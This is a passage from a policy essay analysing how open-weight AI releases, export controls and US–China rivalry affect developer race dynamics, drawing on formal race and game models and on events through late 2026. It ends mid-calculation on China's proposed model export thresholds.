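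A leader with many close rivals can't easily pause. Suppose a safety mechanism takes six months to design, build and test after the rest of an AI system works. A developer that is a year ahead can take those six months and stay in front, but one that is three months ahead would lose its lead, possibly to someone less careful. A safety mechanism that makes the system a hundred times slower creates the same problem. The more developers there are near the front, the more likely at least one will go ahead without safeguards.

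Bostrom's argument applies more strongly to weights than to code, though he didn't consider the release of weights separately. A company that publishes its training code leaves everyone else to pay for their own training runs. If it publishes the weights, it also gives away what its computing power and data produced. Releasing weights therefore reduces some of the inequality that Bostrom expected to remain after developers had shared their algorithms.

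He also makes substantial arguments for openness. Outsiders can examine an open system for flaws, and he suggests that this may help safety more than capability, because developers get constant feedback on what their system can do and so are more likely to fool themselves about its safety than about its capability. Openness also makes it harder for one company to keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself, and preventing that was one of the original reasons for founding OpenAI.

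He is less sure of this last point than OpenAI's founders were. If computing power is the bottleneck, sharing algorithms favours the governments and companies that already have the most computers. If the bottleneck is one missing idea, sharing everything else makes a small group more likely to find it and win outright.

Because of these conflicting effects, Bostrom judges each kind of openness separately. He thinks sharing safety techniques is clearly good, and openness about a project's goals and governance is generally good too. Openness about capabilities helps society prepare but may intensify the race. The effect of sharing science and code depends largely on timing. Work that a developer publishes long before the critical stage would probably have spread by then anyway, so publishing it early does little harm.

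Base models go out of date quickly, so if the dangerous stage is still several model generations away, releasing weights today may have little effect on who leads when it arrives. Releases would matter more if they helped a company attract the staff, customers and money to stay in the race until then.

### When sharing calms a race

Bostrom also argues that openness can make developers less desperate to win. If they expect to share the benefits of advanced AI even when someone else builds it first, they have less reason to put speed before safety and may find it easier to cooperate. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) notes that many people reasonably fear that the power to create advanced AI will become concentrated. A published model gives them some assurance that they won't be shut out.

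In the race model, open release can lower enmity, and Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technologies as a way to do so. But it can also shrink the leader's lead. The leader's safety level is the lead divided by enmity (Δ/e), so open release makes the leader more careful only if enmity falls by a larger proportion than the lead does.

In the earlier example, the lead fell from 0.6 to 0.2. To keep the safety level at 0.75, enmity would have to fall from 0.8 to about 0.27, which is a lot to expect from an open release. If the release had cut the lead only to 0.5, a fall in enmity to 0.6 would have raised the safety level to 0.83. If the lead is larger than enmity both before and after the release, the leader takes full precautions either way.

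Open release should most reassure those who mainly want to use AI. A bank or a mid-sized country that can download a model a few months behind the best has most of what it needs. Neither was probably going to race for the frontier anyway, though the country might have paid for a national project for fear of being excluded. A government that wants a military advantage is much less reassured, because its enemies can download the same model.

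The promise to share must also be credible. Bostrom points out that a developer that can stop sharing at the critical time has not really committed itself to share. Although nobody can recall a model once its weights are published, nothing obliges its developer to publish the next one. Meta and Alibaba have each kept a recent flagship model closed. A rival that depends on such companies has reason to keep building its own models.

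Both effects are probably weak at present among the few companies at the frontier. Open models are too far behind to change how the leaders rank, and sharing them doesn't guarantee anyone a share in the leaders' next models. Open release seems more likely to matter among companies and countries just behind the frontier, which are deciding whose models to build on.

### The American response to DeepSeek-R1

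DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 is the best-known case of an open model alarming a rival. The investor Marc Andreessen compared it to Sputnik, the satellite whose launch in 1957 started the space race. *China's Lead in Open-Source AI Jolts Washington and Silicon Valley*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, reported that US officials feared Chinese models would become the world's standard and that Beijing would exploit this. In July the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for "leading open models founded on American values".

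The effects of R1's openness are hard to isolate because the model was news for several reasons. Grogan thinks R1 destroyed the case for expensive pretraining because of its reported training cost and its performance, both of which would have been news even if DeepSeek had not released the weights. The desire for American open models is easier to trace to the release, because people feared that developers everywhere would adopt Chinese models they could download for free.

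A race would also require Chinese companies to react to American ones, and there is little evidence that they did. Chinese companies had their own reasons to publish. They first undercut each other's prices for closed models, and by the summer of 2025 they were competing for users by releasing open ones. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told the Journal that China supports open-source projects as a fallback in case it loses access to American technology. Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax began their rapid series of releases in July, before OpenAI published an open model in August.

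### Why OpenAI released gpt-oss

OpenAI's decision is better documented. In February 2025, soon after R1 came out, someone in a Reddit question session asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about releasing weights. He replied that he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history", but that not all his colleagues agreed and that it wasn't the highest priority, as Willison records. In March, Altman promised an open model, which OpenAI planned for July and released on 5 August, according to VentureBeat (2025).

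OpenAI gave different reasons for releasing gpt-oss in two posts published on the same day. The technical announcement, *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), mentions research, innovation and customers who can't afford proprietary models, and doesn't name a Chinese rival. The policy post, *Open weights and AI for all* (2025), describes AI models as "a form of soft power", expresses OpenAI's hope that "swing states" will build on democratic AI instead of autocratic AI, and presents the release as support for the AI Action Plan.

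Altman was more direct with the broadcaster CNBC that month. He said that without such a release, most of the world would have built on Chinese open models. This wasn't the only factor, he said, but it "loomed large", according to NDTV. Outsiders are unlikely to get a much clearer admission of motive, although a company that wants political support in Washington also has a reason to talk about China.

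Chinese open releases helped cause an American one, but it is much less clear that they made OpenAI careless. Engadget's *OpenAI's first new open-weight LLMs in six years are here* reports that the company delayed gpt-oss several times for more safety testing and refinement. OpenAI also trained versions of the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, asked three outside expert groups to review the method, and concluded that these versions stayed below its own threshold for high risk. This is mostly OpenAI's own account, but a careless company would probably not have missed its July date to run more tests.

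OpenAI also gave up little of its lead. It described gpt-oss-120b as nearly equal to o4-mini, one of its smaller closed models, and released the much stronger GPT-5 two days later without publishing the weights. It was competing for developers and governments that want to run their own models, while separately continuing its effort to build the most capable system.

How hard companies will fight for that market depends on what they can gain. OpenAI argues that each developer who adopts an open model makes it more useful to the others, as happened with the operating system Linux. The blogger bturtel, in *Flooding the AI Frontier*, doubts that this ties users down, because language models all take ordinary text and a programmer can often replace one with another by changing a single setting. The Singaporean bank OCBC uses about ten open models and switches when it likes a new one. But Xu and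 colleagues found that experience with one family of models makes switching harder, so users are probably tied down somewhat. If users can leave easily, becoming the world's standard is worth less than the rhetoric suggests, and companies have less reason to race for it.

### Price pressure on closed laboratories

Closed laboratories have to charge for their models while others give away slightly older equivalents. bturtel compares Chinese open models to the subsidised factories that undercut American manufacturers. He asks why anyone would spend billions on training when a better free model might appear the next day. His start-up trains on open models and benefits from low prices, so he is arguing against his commercial interest.

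OpenAI itself added to this pressure by releasing gpt-oss. Albergotti (2025), in *OpenAI launches new open models, rivaling offerings by DeepSeek and Meta*, described the models as good enough to compete with some of the company's own closed products.

This is ordinary commercial competition, and it could slow a race or speed it up. Lower prices leave less money for the next training run, which would slow everyone down. The American telecommunications agency NTIA notes in *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, part of its study of open weights, that reliance on open models might weaken the incentive for expensive research. But if customers will pay only for what they can't get free, a closed laboratory has a reason to hurry, because it must stay well ahead of the open models to earn anything.

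AI laboratories don't seem to have run short of money. OpenAI's paid business was growing quickly when it released gpt-oss, and ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users. After R1, Anthropic raised $13 billion in September 2025 and another $30 billion in February 2026, the second time at a $380 billion valuation. Grogan, who reports these figures, attributes such valuations partly to cloud companies that invest in AI laboratories and get the money back as payment for computing. Even if he is right, the laboratories could still pay for large training runs.

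That fits NTIA's expectation that open weights would have little effect on competition among the most advanced developers, who need enormous computing resources, and more effect on the market for products built with their models. Free models may still have made the leading developers hurry. But each of them also had rivals with closed models close behind, and would have faced that pressure without any open release.

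### Llama and two militaries

Llama's military use began with the model's spread to China. Reuters' *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* reported on 1 November 2024 that Chinese research institutions linked to the People's Liberation Army had adapted Llama for possible military work. The researchers had described the tool, ChatBIT, in a June paper. According to GZERO Media, they built it for "dialogue and question-answering tasks in the military field".

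Meta's terms prohibited military use but evidently didn't prevent it. The published weights made this particular chatbot possible. China may have gained little, since a chatbot described in an academic paper is far from a working weapon and its developers could have started from another model. William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Reuters in a passage reprinted by Profit that he saw no way to keep China "out of the cookie jar". He explained that China's best scientists work too closely with America's, which would be true even if Meta had never published a model.

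Within days Meta announced that US defence and national security agencies, and their contractors, could use Llama. Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* that responsible uses of open models would help the United States in "the global race for AI leadership". Meta offered similar access to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, according to Engadget's *Meta opens its Llama AI models to government agencies for national security*. In 2025 it extended the programme to more allies and again linked Llama's adoption to American and allied leadership in AI.

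The defence work on Llama probably began before the Reuters story. Fortune (2024) reports that the defence contractor Scale AI was already fine-tuning Llama to help plan operations and find adversaries' weaknesses, and Meta could hardly have arranged all this in the weekend between the story and its announcement. The timing does suggest that the story influenced when Meta made the announcement, or how it worded it. Gizmodo's headline linked the two events, but they are weak evidence that one side armed because the other had.

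Anthropic, a closed laboratory, made the same move at about the same time. *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* reports that it offered its Claude models to US defence and intelligence agencies through the data company Palantir. ChatBIT was not built on Claude, so it probably doesn't explain Anthropic's decision. The more likely cause of both moves is that the American government wanted AI for defence and the companies wanted its business. Rivalry with China was a reason the companies could give in public.

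OpenAI released gpt-oss in response to a rival's open models, without an obvious loss of caution. Meta, citing a global race, relaxed its ban on military, warfare and espionage uses for the United States and its allies, but the evidence that an open release prompted this is weaker than in OpenAI's case.

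## Why rules that bind only some actors can speed the race

Governments can add to the pressure on developers or relieve it. Much depends on whom their rules leave out, and a rule can be lopsided in four ways:

- Between countries. An American law against open release would bind Meta and Nvidia but not Alibaba.
- Between open and closed models. A law can place duties on companies that keep their weights private and exempt those that publish, or the reverse.
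- Between chips and weights. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but anyone in China can download weights that an American company trained on those chips.
- Between making a model and using one. A government can limit who trains powerful models while letting anyone send them requests through an API.

A rule that binds only some actors can make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on whom it slows. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.25. If a rule slows only the second team, as chip controls might, and the lead grows to 0.4, the safety level rises to 0.5. If a rule instead slows the leader without making its AI safer, and the lead shrinks to 0.1, the safety level falls to about 0.13.

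Suppose a law binds only the leader and holds its safety level at 0.75. The second team will then win by setting its own safety level just under 0.55. The country with the rule loses the race, but the risk of disaster falls from 75% to about 45%, because the second team no longer competes with a leader that neglects safety. Few governments would accept that outcome for long, so a one-sided safety rule is hardest to sustain when the race is close.

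### A game between two countries

Suppose countries A and B each decide whether to permit or restrict open releases by their own companies. Each country ranks the four possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The table shows A's ranking under two sets of beliefs. B's ranking is the same with the countries' roles swapped.

| A's choice | B's choice | Leadership first | Safety first |
|---|---|---|---|
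| Permit | Restrict | 4 | 3 |
| Restrict | Restrict | 3 | 4 |
| Permit | Permit | 2 | 2 |
| Restrict | Permit | 1 | 1 |

If A puts leadership first, it does better by permitting, whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 when B restricts, and 2 instead of 1 when B permits. B reasons the same way, so the two are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both permit and get 2, although each would get 3 if both restricted.

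If both countries put safety first, A still permits when B permits, but it restricts when B restricts, because it prefers mutual restraint (4) to permitting alone (3). Mutual restraint and mutual permission are then both stable, since neither country gains by changing course alone, and the outcome depends on whether each trusts the other to restrict. Suppose the rankings are amounts and q is the probability A assigns to B restricting. Restricting is then worth 4q + 1(1 − q), or 1 + 3q, to A, and permitting is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q. A should restrict only if q is more than one half.

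The two orderings differ only in their top two places. Putting leadership first makes sense for a government that wants the world to build on its models and thinks this is worth the harm they might do. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan and OpenAI's remarks about soft power lean toward this ordering. Putting safety first makes sense for a government that mainly fears criminals or terrorists, who can download a model from any country. One country's releases are enough to create that danger, so a country that is alone in restricting releases loses users and is no safer.

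Some supporters of openness hold a third view. They prefer mutual permission to mutual restraint because they think open models do more good than harm, whoever publishes them. They would also permit open release in every case, but they see no dilemma in this and would consider a treaty limiting open release a loss.

The two countries may rank leadership and safety differently. If B puts leadership first, it will permit regardless of what A does, and A's best response is to permit too, even if A puts safety first. Restraint requires both governments to prefer it and to believe that the other does, unless repeated dealings or a treaty with penalties change the payoffs.

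### "If we restrict, they will fill the gap"

This argument, common in Washington, is a prediction that B will permit. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that shutting down American open releases probably wouldn't slow China and would shift the spread of open AI towards Chinese models. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that domestic rules penalising open models would hand other countries the lead in them.

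The argument assumes that Chinese companies will keep publishing their models. But Alibaba already keeps its flagship closed, and China's proposed export licences could stop others from publishing theirs. An American restriction might also encourage Chinese companies to publish less. They give models away partly to win users, and they could more easily start charging if fewer free American models competed with theirs. But several Chinese laboratories also compete with one another, which would keep some pressure on them to publish.

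Chinese models must also be good substitutes for the American ones that a restriction would remove. Cursor's choice of Kimi K2.5 shows that they can be. How good they have to be depends on where Washington sets the limit. If it restricted only models as capable as the newest closed ones, attackers might have to wait 4 to 8 months for an equally capable Chinese open model, and defenders could use that time to fix weaknesses. If it set the limit lower, Chinese substitutes would already exist, so the restriction would achieve little. Some users would not switch to a Chinese model either way. A defence contractor, for example, would probably pay for a closed American one.

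Losing users matters more if adoption brings lasting influence. According to Just Security, the country whose models become the building blocks of AI will gain "enduring influence" over security and standards. It reports that Chinese models made up 41% of Hugging Face downloads over the past year, but notes that downloads alone don't translate into products or revenue.

Brookings unintentionally weakens this part of the case. It expects people everywhere to adopt the best models, whichever country they come from, unless trade barriers stop them. If users switch that easily, a country that loses them can win them back with a better model. Llama's history supports this, since Qwen overtook it in downloads within about two and a half years of the first Llama's release. The switching costs that Xu and colleagues describe may prolong a country's influence, but perhaps for only a few generations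 of models.

Finally, the argument holds only if the restricting country loses more than it gains in safety. If Chinese companies are certain to publish equivalent models, the safety gain is close to zero and even a small loss outweighs it. If they will do so only months later, a government has to weigh the benefit of that delay against the loss of users. Neither essay makes this comparison. Brookings argues that open models are not inherently less secure, partly because anyone can examine them, while Just Security accepts that the concerns about misuse are real but doesn't estimate the risk. The answer could easily differ between a model that writes ordinary software and one that could help someone make a biological weapon.

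The argument is strongest against a broad American limit on models that Chinese companies already match, and much weaker against a narrow limit at the frontier. It can also become self-fulfilling. Officials in Beijing can make the same argument about American companies, and if both governments believe it, neither will limit its own companies' models, even if both would have preferred mutual restraint.

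### The AI Diffusion Rule

The clearest example of a rule that favoured open models is the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued it in January 2025, shortly before President Biden left office. Most of the rule concerned chips, but it also created a control on model weights, numbered 4E091.

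Under export control 4E091, a company would have needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations, with exceptions for companies from 18 allies and partners. The control also covered weights trained abroad on certain American chips, so it applied to some foreign developers too. The threshold was high enough that even GPT-5 used only about two-thirds of that amount, by Epoch AI's speculative estimate.

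The rule required no licence for open-weight models, however much computation had gone into them. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that the control on closed models, 4E091, also exempted any model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published one. If a company had published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, every closed model below that level would have become exempt. A single open release could therefore have loosened the rules for everyone else, although there is little point in guarding a model that is weaker than a free one.

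The contrast is clearest in the security requirements for data centres abroad that store controlled weights, which appear in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text. The data centres had to keep the weights on dedicated devices in windowless server areas, and they needed either round-the-clock patrols or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time. The same list ended by stating that nothing in it prevented anyone from intentionally publishing weights.

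The bureau worried about theft because stolen weights can be copied and sent anywhere instantly, but so can published weights. The bureau justified the exemption as consistent with its general practice. Licensing would also have been hard to apply to open release, because a developer that publishes weights can't identify every future downloader. Requiring a licence for each export would therefore amount to a ban.

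The rule was stricter about further training. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) notes that fine-tuning counted towards the 10^26-operation threshold, so the rule measured something close to cumulative compute. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, a closed model built on an open one came under the control if its additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a 25% share. Without this provision, a company could have trained a published model much further in private and still claimed the exemption for open models.

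Composer 2.5 would have fallen outside the control. Cursor supplied 85% of its compute, far above the 25% threshold, but the total was only about 2.8 to 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP, well below the 10^26 baseline. A company whose derivative did cross the baseline could still have avoided the control by publishing the model's weights.

The government never enforced the rule, so nobody can say from experience whether it would have encouraged open release. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. That week the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. It also told officials not to enforce the rule in the meantime, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The government formally rescinded the rule in November 2026, in a new rule on chips that also removed 4E091, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced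 Computing* (2026). The new rule states that the old one "has never been enforced", as quoted by The Vanguard USA (2026).

Opponents had used the gap argument against the rule's limits on chips. ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reports that Nvidia and AMD, which stood to lose sales, warned that the restrictions could push some countries towards Chinese technology. The argument is easier to make for models than for chips, because a Chinese manufacturer has to make another chip to replace each one the US withholds, while any number of new users can adopt a model that a Chinese company has already published.

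### How a rule changes what developers publish

*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses a game to study how developers might respond to a rule like this. In the game, a generalist makes a base model and a specialist fine-tunes it. The generalist chooses the model's openness, ω, from 0 (not released) to 1 (fully open), where a value just above 0 means the model is fully closed in practice. Before that choice, a regulator sets a threshold θ and a penalty p, which the generalist pays if ω is below θ. The penalty can represent the cost of duties that open models are exempt from.

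The base model starts with performance α₀, and the specialist raises it to α₁. The generalist's profit is

(εω + δ(1 − ω))α₁ − α₀ω − cα₁(1 − ω) − p

where p applies only below the threshold. The share of revenue that the two companies agree on for a closed model is δ, and ε is the gain in reputation from an open one. The term α₀ω is the cost of preparing and documenting a release. The last cost, c, is for hosting the model. The generalist bears it for a closed model, and the specialist takes over more of it as the model becomes more open. Openness also makes the specialist's fine-tuning cheaper.

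Without regulation, generalists with strong models tend to keep them closed, because they can charge for them as they are. Generalists with weaker models need a specialist's improvements to earn much, so they more often choose partial openness. Qiu and colleagues consider this consistent with actual releases, such as Google's weaker open models and stronger closed ones.

Regulation can then have three effects. If the threshold is high and the penalty too low to justify meeting it, the generalist keeps the model closed and pays. Both companies lose and nothing becomes more open. If the threshold and the penalty are both too high, the generalist may withdraw the model altogether. The boundary between staying closed and complying lies at

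p = θ(δ + α₀/α₁ − ε − c)α₁

The penalty needed therefore rises with a stricter threshold or a larger share of closed revenue, and falls with greater reputational gains or hosting costs.

When the base model is weak, a well-chosen rule can benefit both companies. In one example, the base model's performance (α₀) is 0.1. Without a rule, the generalist keeps the model almost fully closed, so the specialist raises performance only to 0.102. A moderate penalty leads the generalist to open the model, the specialist improves it much more, and both companies earn more. The generalist wouldn't have opened the model without the penalty, because the penalty also gives it a larger share of the revenue in their bargain.

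With a strong base model, a rule that the generalist obeys can still increase openness and final performance, but it moves profit from the generalist to the specialist. Frontier developers have the most revenue to lose by opening their models, so it would take the largest penalty to make them do so. The Diffusion Rule applied only to very large models, and licences and guards probably cost little compared with what those models could earn. Even if the government had enforced the rule, it probably would not have led many companies to publish their models.

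Qiu and colleagues' model has no rival developers and no safety harms, so it can't show that a rule speeds up a race. They suggest that companies may also feel pressure to meet an openness threshold if they expect competitors to, but they leave this for future work. The model also treats openness as a single number, although a company can publish its weights and keep its data secret.

### Chip controls and Chinese open release

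A common claim is that American chip controls drove Chinese companies to publish their models. According to this argument, the companies didn't have enough advanced chips to serve the whole world from their own data centres, so they gave the weights away and let users supply the hardware.

Hosting costs in Qiu and colleagues' model show how this could work. The model gives both players the same hosting cost, but chip controls raise it mainly for the Chinese developer, since many of its foreign users can still buy or rent American chips. Suppose α₀ is 0.1, δ is 0.6, ε is 0.25 and hosting costs 0.1 for both players. The generalist, here the Chinese developer, does best by keeping its model closed, which earns a profit of 0.05, compared with 0.0375 if the model is fully open. If only the generalist's hosting cost rises to 0.3 and the revenue share stays the same, its profit from a closed model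 falls to 0.03 and full openness becomes its best choice. Chip controls may also leave Chinese developers with weaker models, which is another reason for openness in this framework.

Chinese companies couldn't lawfully buy the most advanced chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in data centres abroad, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became major importers of AI chips as data centres there sold computing to Chinese customers. A company that could rent chips in Malaysia could also have served foreign users from there.

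Renting chips may not have been a secure basis for a global business. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the legal position as unsettled. The bureau had previously advised that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside its export rules, but it now maintains that its 2023 rules already prohibited this for Chinese companies. A cautious company that could find chips to rent might therefore still have preferred to publish its weights and leave the hosting to others.

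Chip controls also can't explain open release on their own, since Meta, Nvidia and Amazon publish models without facing them. The controls probably added to other reasons many Chinese companies had for open release, such as winning users, but the evidence is circumstantial.

The American rule of November 2026 also restricts renting, so it offers a partial test of whether a shortage of hosting capacity drives Chinese companies to publish their models. If it does, they should now publish more, though China's proposed export licences could prevent this and hide the effect.

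## What Washington and Beijing did in 2026

In 2026, Washington restricted foreign access to two closed American models and later restricted Chinese access to American chips. Beijing proposed export licences for the weights of China's most advanced models. Neither government is publicly known to have stopped a company from publishing weights.

Much of what made the news was only a proposal or a leak:

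| Measure | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US: removal of DeepSeek models from Pentagon systems | December 2025 | Law |
| US: licences for foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 June | Unpublished order, later relaxed |
| US: bans on particular Chinese models | July | Press report |
| US: China FIREWALL Act | 1 October | Bill |
| US: defence bill, section 1651 | October | Bill |
| China: licences for advanced AI technology | 16 October | Draft |
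| China: registration before export | 16 October | In force |
| US: limits on renting chips to Chinese companies | 16 November | In force since 19 November |
| US: disclosure of Chinese models by companies that use them | November | Press report |
| US: export blacklisting of an Alibaba subsidiary | 23 November | In force |

### The letter to Anthropic

The US order in June applied to an American company, Anthropic, but not to its Chinese rivals. Days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department sent it a letter requiring an export licence before any foreign person could use either model. According to Mondaq, the department reportedly relied on its powers over exports to military-intelligence users, and it never published the letter. A second letter on 26 June exempted certain "trusted partners". Fable 5 returned on 1 July with extra safeguards, while Mythos 5 remained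 limited to approved American institutions.

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 in mid-June, so foreign customers who had lost Fable 5 could download a Chinese model instead. This was the year's closest thing to a test of the argument that Chinese models fill any gap an American restriction leaves, but the suspension lasted less than three weeks, which was too short for a good test. Chinese models handled about 61% of OpenRouter's tokens in mid-2026, but they are also cheaper, so that figure doesn't show how many customers switched because of the letter.

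The damage to trust may last longer than the suspension did. At the G7 summit in June, President Macron of France warned that if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight, it would hurt both the economies that build on American AI and the American companies that sell it. Customers who share that worry have a reason to prefer models whose weights they can keep.

### American proposals against Chinese models

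Washington's debate about Chinese open models intensified after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July. The New York Times reported that the White House favoured bans on particular models over a blanket ban, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. It also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for restrictions, although OpenAI had signed an industry letter against regulating open weights. Both companies face price pressure from Chinese models, so they have a commercial interest in restrictions as well as the security concerns they cite.

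*Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes two other measures that the administration was reportedly considering by September. One was to put Moonshot on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that companies may not supply with controlled American technology without a licence. This could have made it harder for Moonshot to train its next model, but it would not have removed K3 from anyone's computers. The other was an executive order making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. This would probably have affected K3 more, because few customers can run such a large model themselves.

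Neither measure had followed by October, and Sharma doubts that a ban on downloads would be lawful. She notes that every restriction Congress has enacted works through the government's purchasing. The defence budget act of December 2025, for example, gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems.

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes two bills that would extend this approach to software built on Chinese models. The China FIREWALL Act would bar federal agencies from buying Chinese models or products that rely on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill names ten Chinese developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, and covers models "substantially derived" from theirs by fine-tuning, distillation or merging. The Pentagon would find it hard to decide whether Composer 2 meets that definition, because its base came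 from Moonshot but Cursor supplied about three-quarters of its compute.

Two Republican House committee chairmen have written to Anysphere, which makes Cursor, as part of an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese AI. They also wrote to Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Qwen, and to DoorDash, which sends some internal tasks to Kimi. In November the Treasury and the White House science office were discussing a plan to make American companies disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use, three people told Reuters. The Straits Times carried the report as *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, which says it was unclear whether the idea was gaining support.

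Disclosure would cost the government little and would leave Chinese models legal. With disclosure, the public might have learned in March which model Cursor had built Composer 2 on. But it could embarrass officials, because Reuters reported in September that a US government website used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

### The distillation dispute

In April Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, accused China of stealing American laboratories' intellectual property on an "industrial scale", referring to distillation. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could sanction Chinese companies found guilty of it.

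In September, Anthropic said it had observed nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models that it linked to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). OpenAI said it had disrupted an effort to extract its models' protected reasoning, and linked part of that effort to people associated with Moonshot.

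Moonshot had said in July that K3's gains came from changes to its architecture, not from distillation. This doesn't flatly contradict Anthropic's account, since a company can collect a rival's answers and still owe most of its progress to something else. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and its count relies on its own judgement of which requests were suspicious. Even an accurate count would not show how much the Chinese models had gained from distillation.

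The US government had imposed no sanctions for distillation by October, so the American companies defended themselves. Zhou reports that Anthropic stopped users from altering a conversation's history to draw out the model's reasoning, built a system to detect bulk extraction, cut suspicious customers' quotas and banned tens of thousands of accounts. Anthropic says these measures reduced the reasoning that outsiders could extract by 90 to 99%, but also lost it some revenue and caused some disruption to legitimate users.

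Some outside evidence suggests that the defences worked. Z.ai had planned to release its flagship GLM-5.5 in November but missed the date, partly because of safeguards against distillation, according to a person familiar with the matter quoted by Reuters. On 23 November Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, built on an existing 750-billion-parameter model.

These defences work only for closed models, because a developer that publishes its weights can't limit how many answers a rival generates. If the defences succeed, they give American companies another reason to keep their best models closed.

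### Renting chips abroad

The United States both loosened and tightened its chip policy during the year. In January the Commerce Department eased direct sales to China by agreeing to consider exports of Nvidia's H200-class chips case by case. The conditions included a limit on quantity and a promise by cloud companies not to transfer model weights trained on the chips. In November the department turned to the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

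The new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, requires licences for exports of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Commerce Department sees an unusually high risk that chips sent to these countries will end up elsewhere. Johnson (2026) notes in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the department skipped the usual period of notice and public comment.

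The rule also covers some data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China. Guidance issued on 1 December requires some operators that already do so to get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The department will decide each request separately, so nobody yet knows how much computing power Chinese companies will lose.

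Moonshot has a lot to lose because it rents its training computers and prefers overseas providers. It released Kimi K2, K2.5 and K3 six months apart. People familiar with the company told Reuters that the gap between releases could grow to a year or more if it lost all overseas computing, and that Kimi K4 might not appear until mid-2027. If closed laboratories kept their pace and no other open developer took Moonshot's place, open models could fall up to about six months further behind closed ones. The new rule could also push GLM-5.5 into 2027.

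Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, told VOA that the two American pressures affect different stages of training. Blocking distillation hurts developers sooner, because they use other models' answers mostly in the later training that produces interim releases. Losing access to rented chips matters more for pretraining, and therefore for the next flagship models.

The November rule could make the race safer, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, provided that American companies use their longer lead to take precautions and Chinese companies don't find other chips. Moonshot is already looking for computing power in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, while Z.ai and DeepSeek are developing systems with Huawei. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for whether such systems can sustain long training runs at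 close to Western performance. If they can, the rule will have delayed Chinese AI companies and given China's chipmakers some important customers.

A week after announcing the rule, the department added seven Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List, including Apex, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore. It cited a risk that they would divert chips and made no complaint about open models. It did not describe a specific violation by Apex, and Alibaba denies there was one, according to Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*.

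### Three tests for a restricted model

China's Commerce Ministry had begun to consider limits months earlier. Over the summer, Reuters reported that the ministry had led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, both closed and open. The limits might apply only to future models, or might never take effect. In Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, the China scholar Graham Webster called the report suggestive but far from conclusive. He pointed out that Beijing already had the power to limit open releases and had not used it.

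On 16 October, the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed in Announcement 48 to add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence.

The licence requirement for advanced models covers their weights, source code, architecture and training methods. It applies if a model meets any one of three tests:

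- Its training took at least 10^26 FLOP.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the global top ten on a measure such as performance, usage, safety or training efficiency.

ChinaTalk (2026) found that no released Chinese model was estimated to have met the first test, 10^26 FLOP, by 20 October. The largest had used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of that amount. Four models met the second test: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 models.

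The two tests give such different results because large Chinese models are mixtures of experts. One of the Qwen models, as its name indicates, has 2.4 trillion parameters but uses only 95 billion of them on each token. By the rule of thumb for training compute, reaching 10^26 FLOP would take

10^26 / (6 × 9.5 × 10^10) ≈ 1.75 × 10^14

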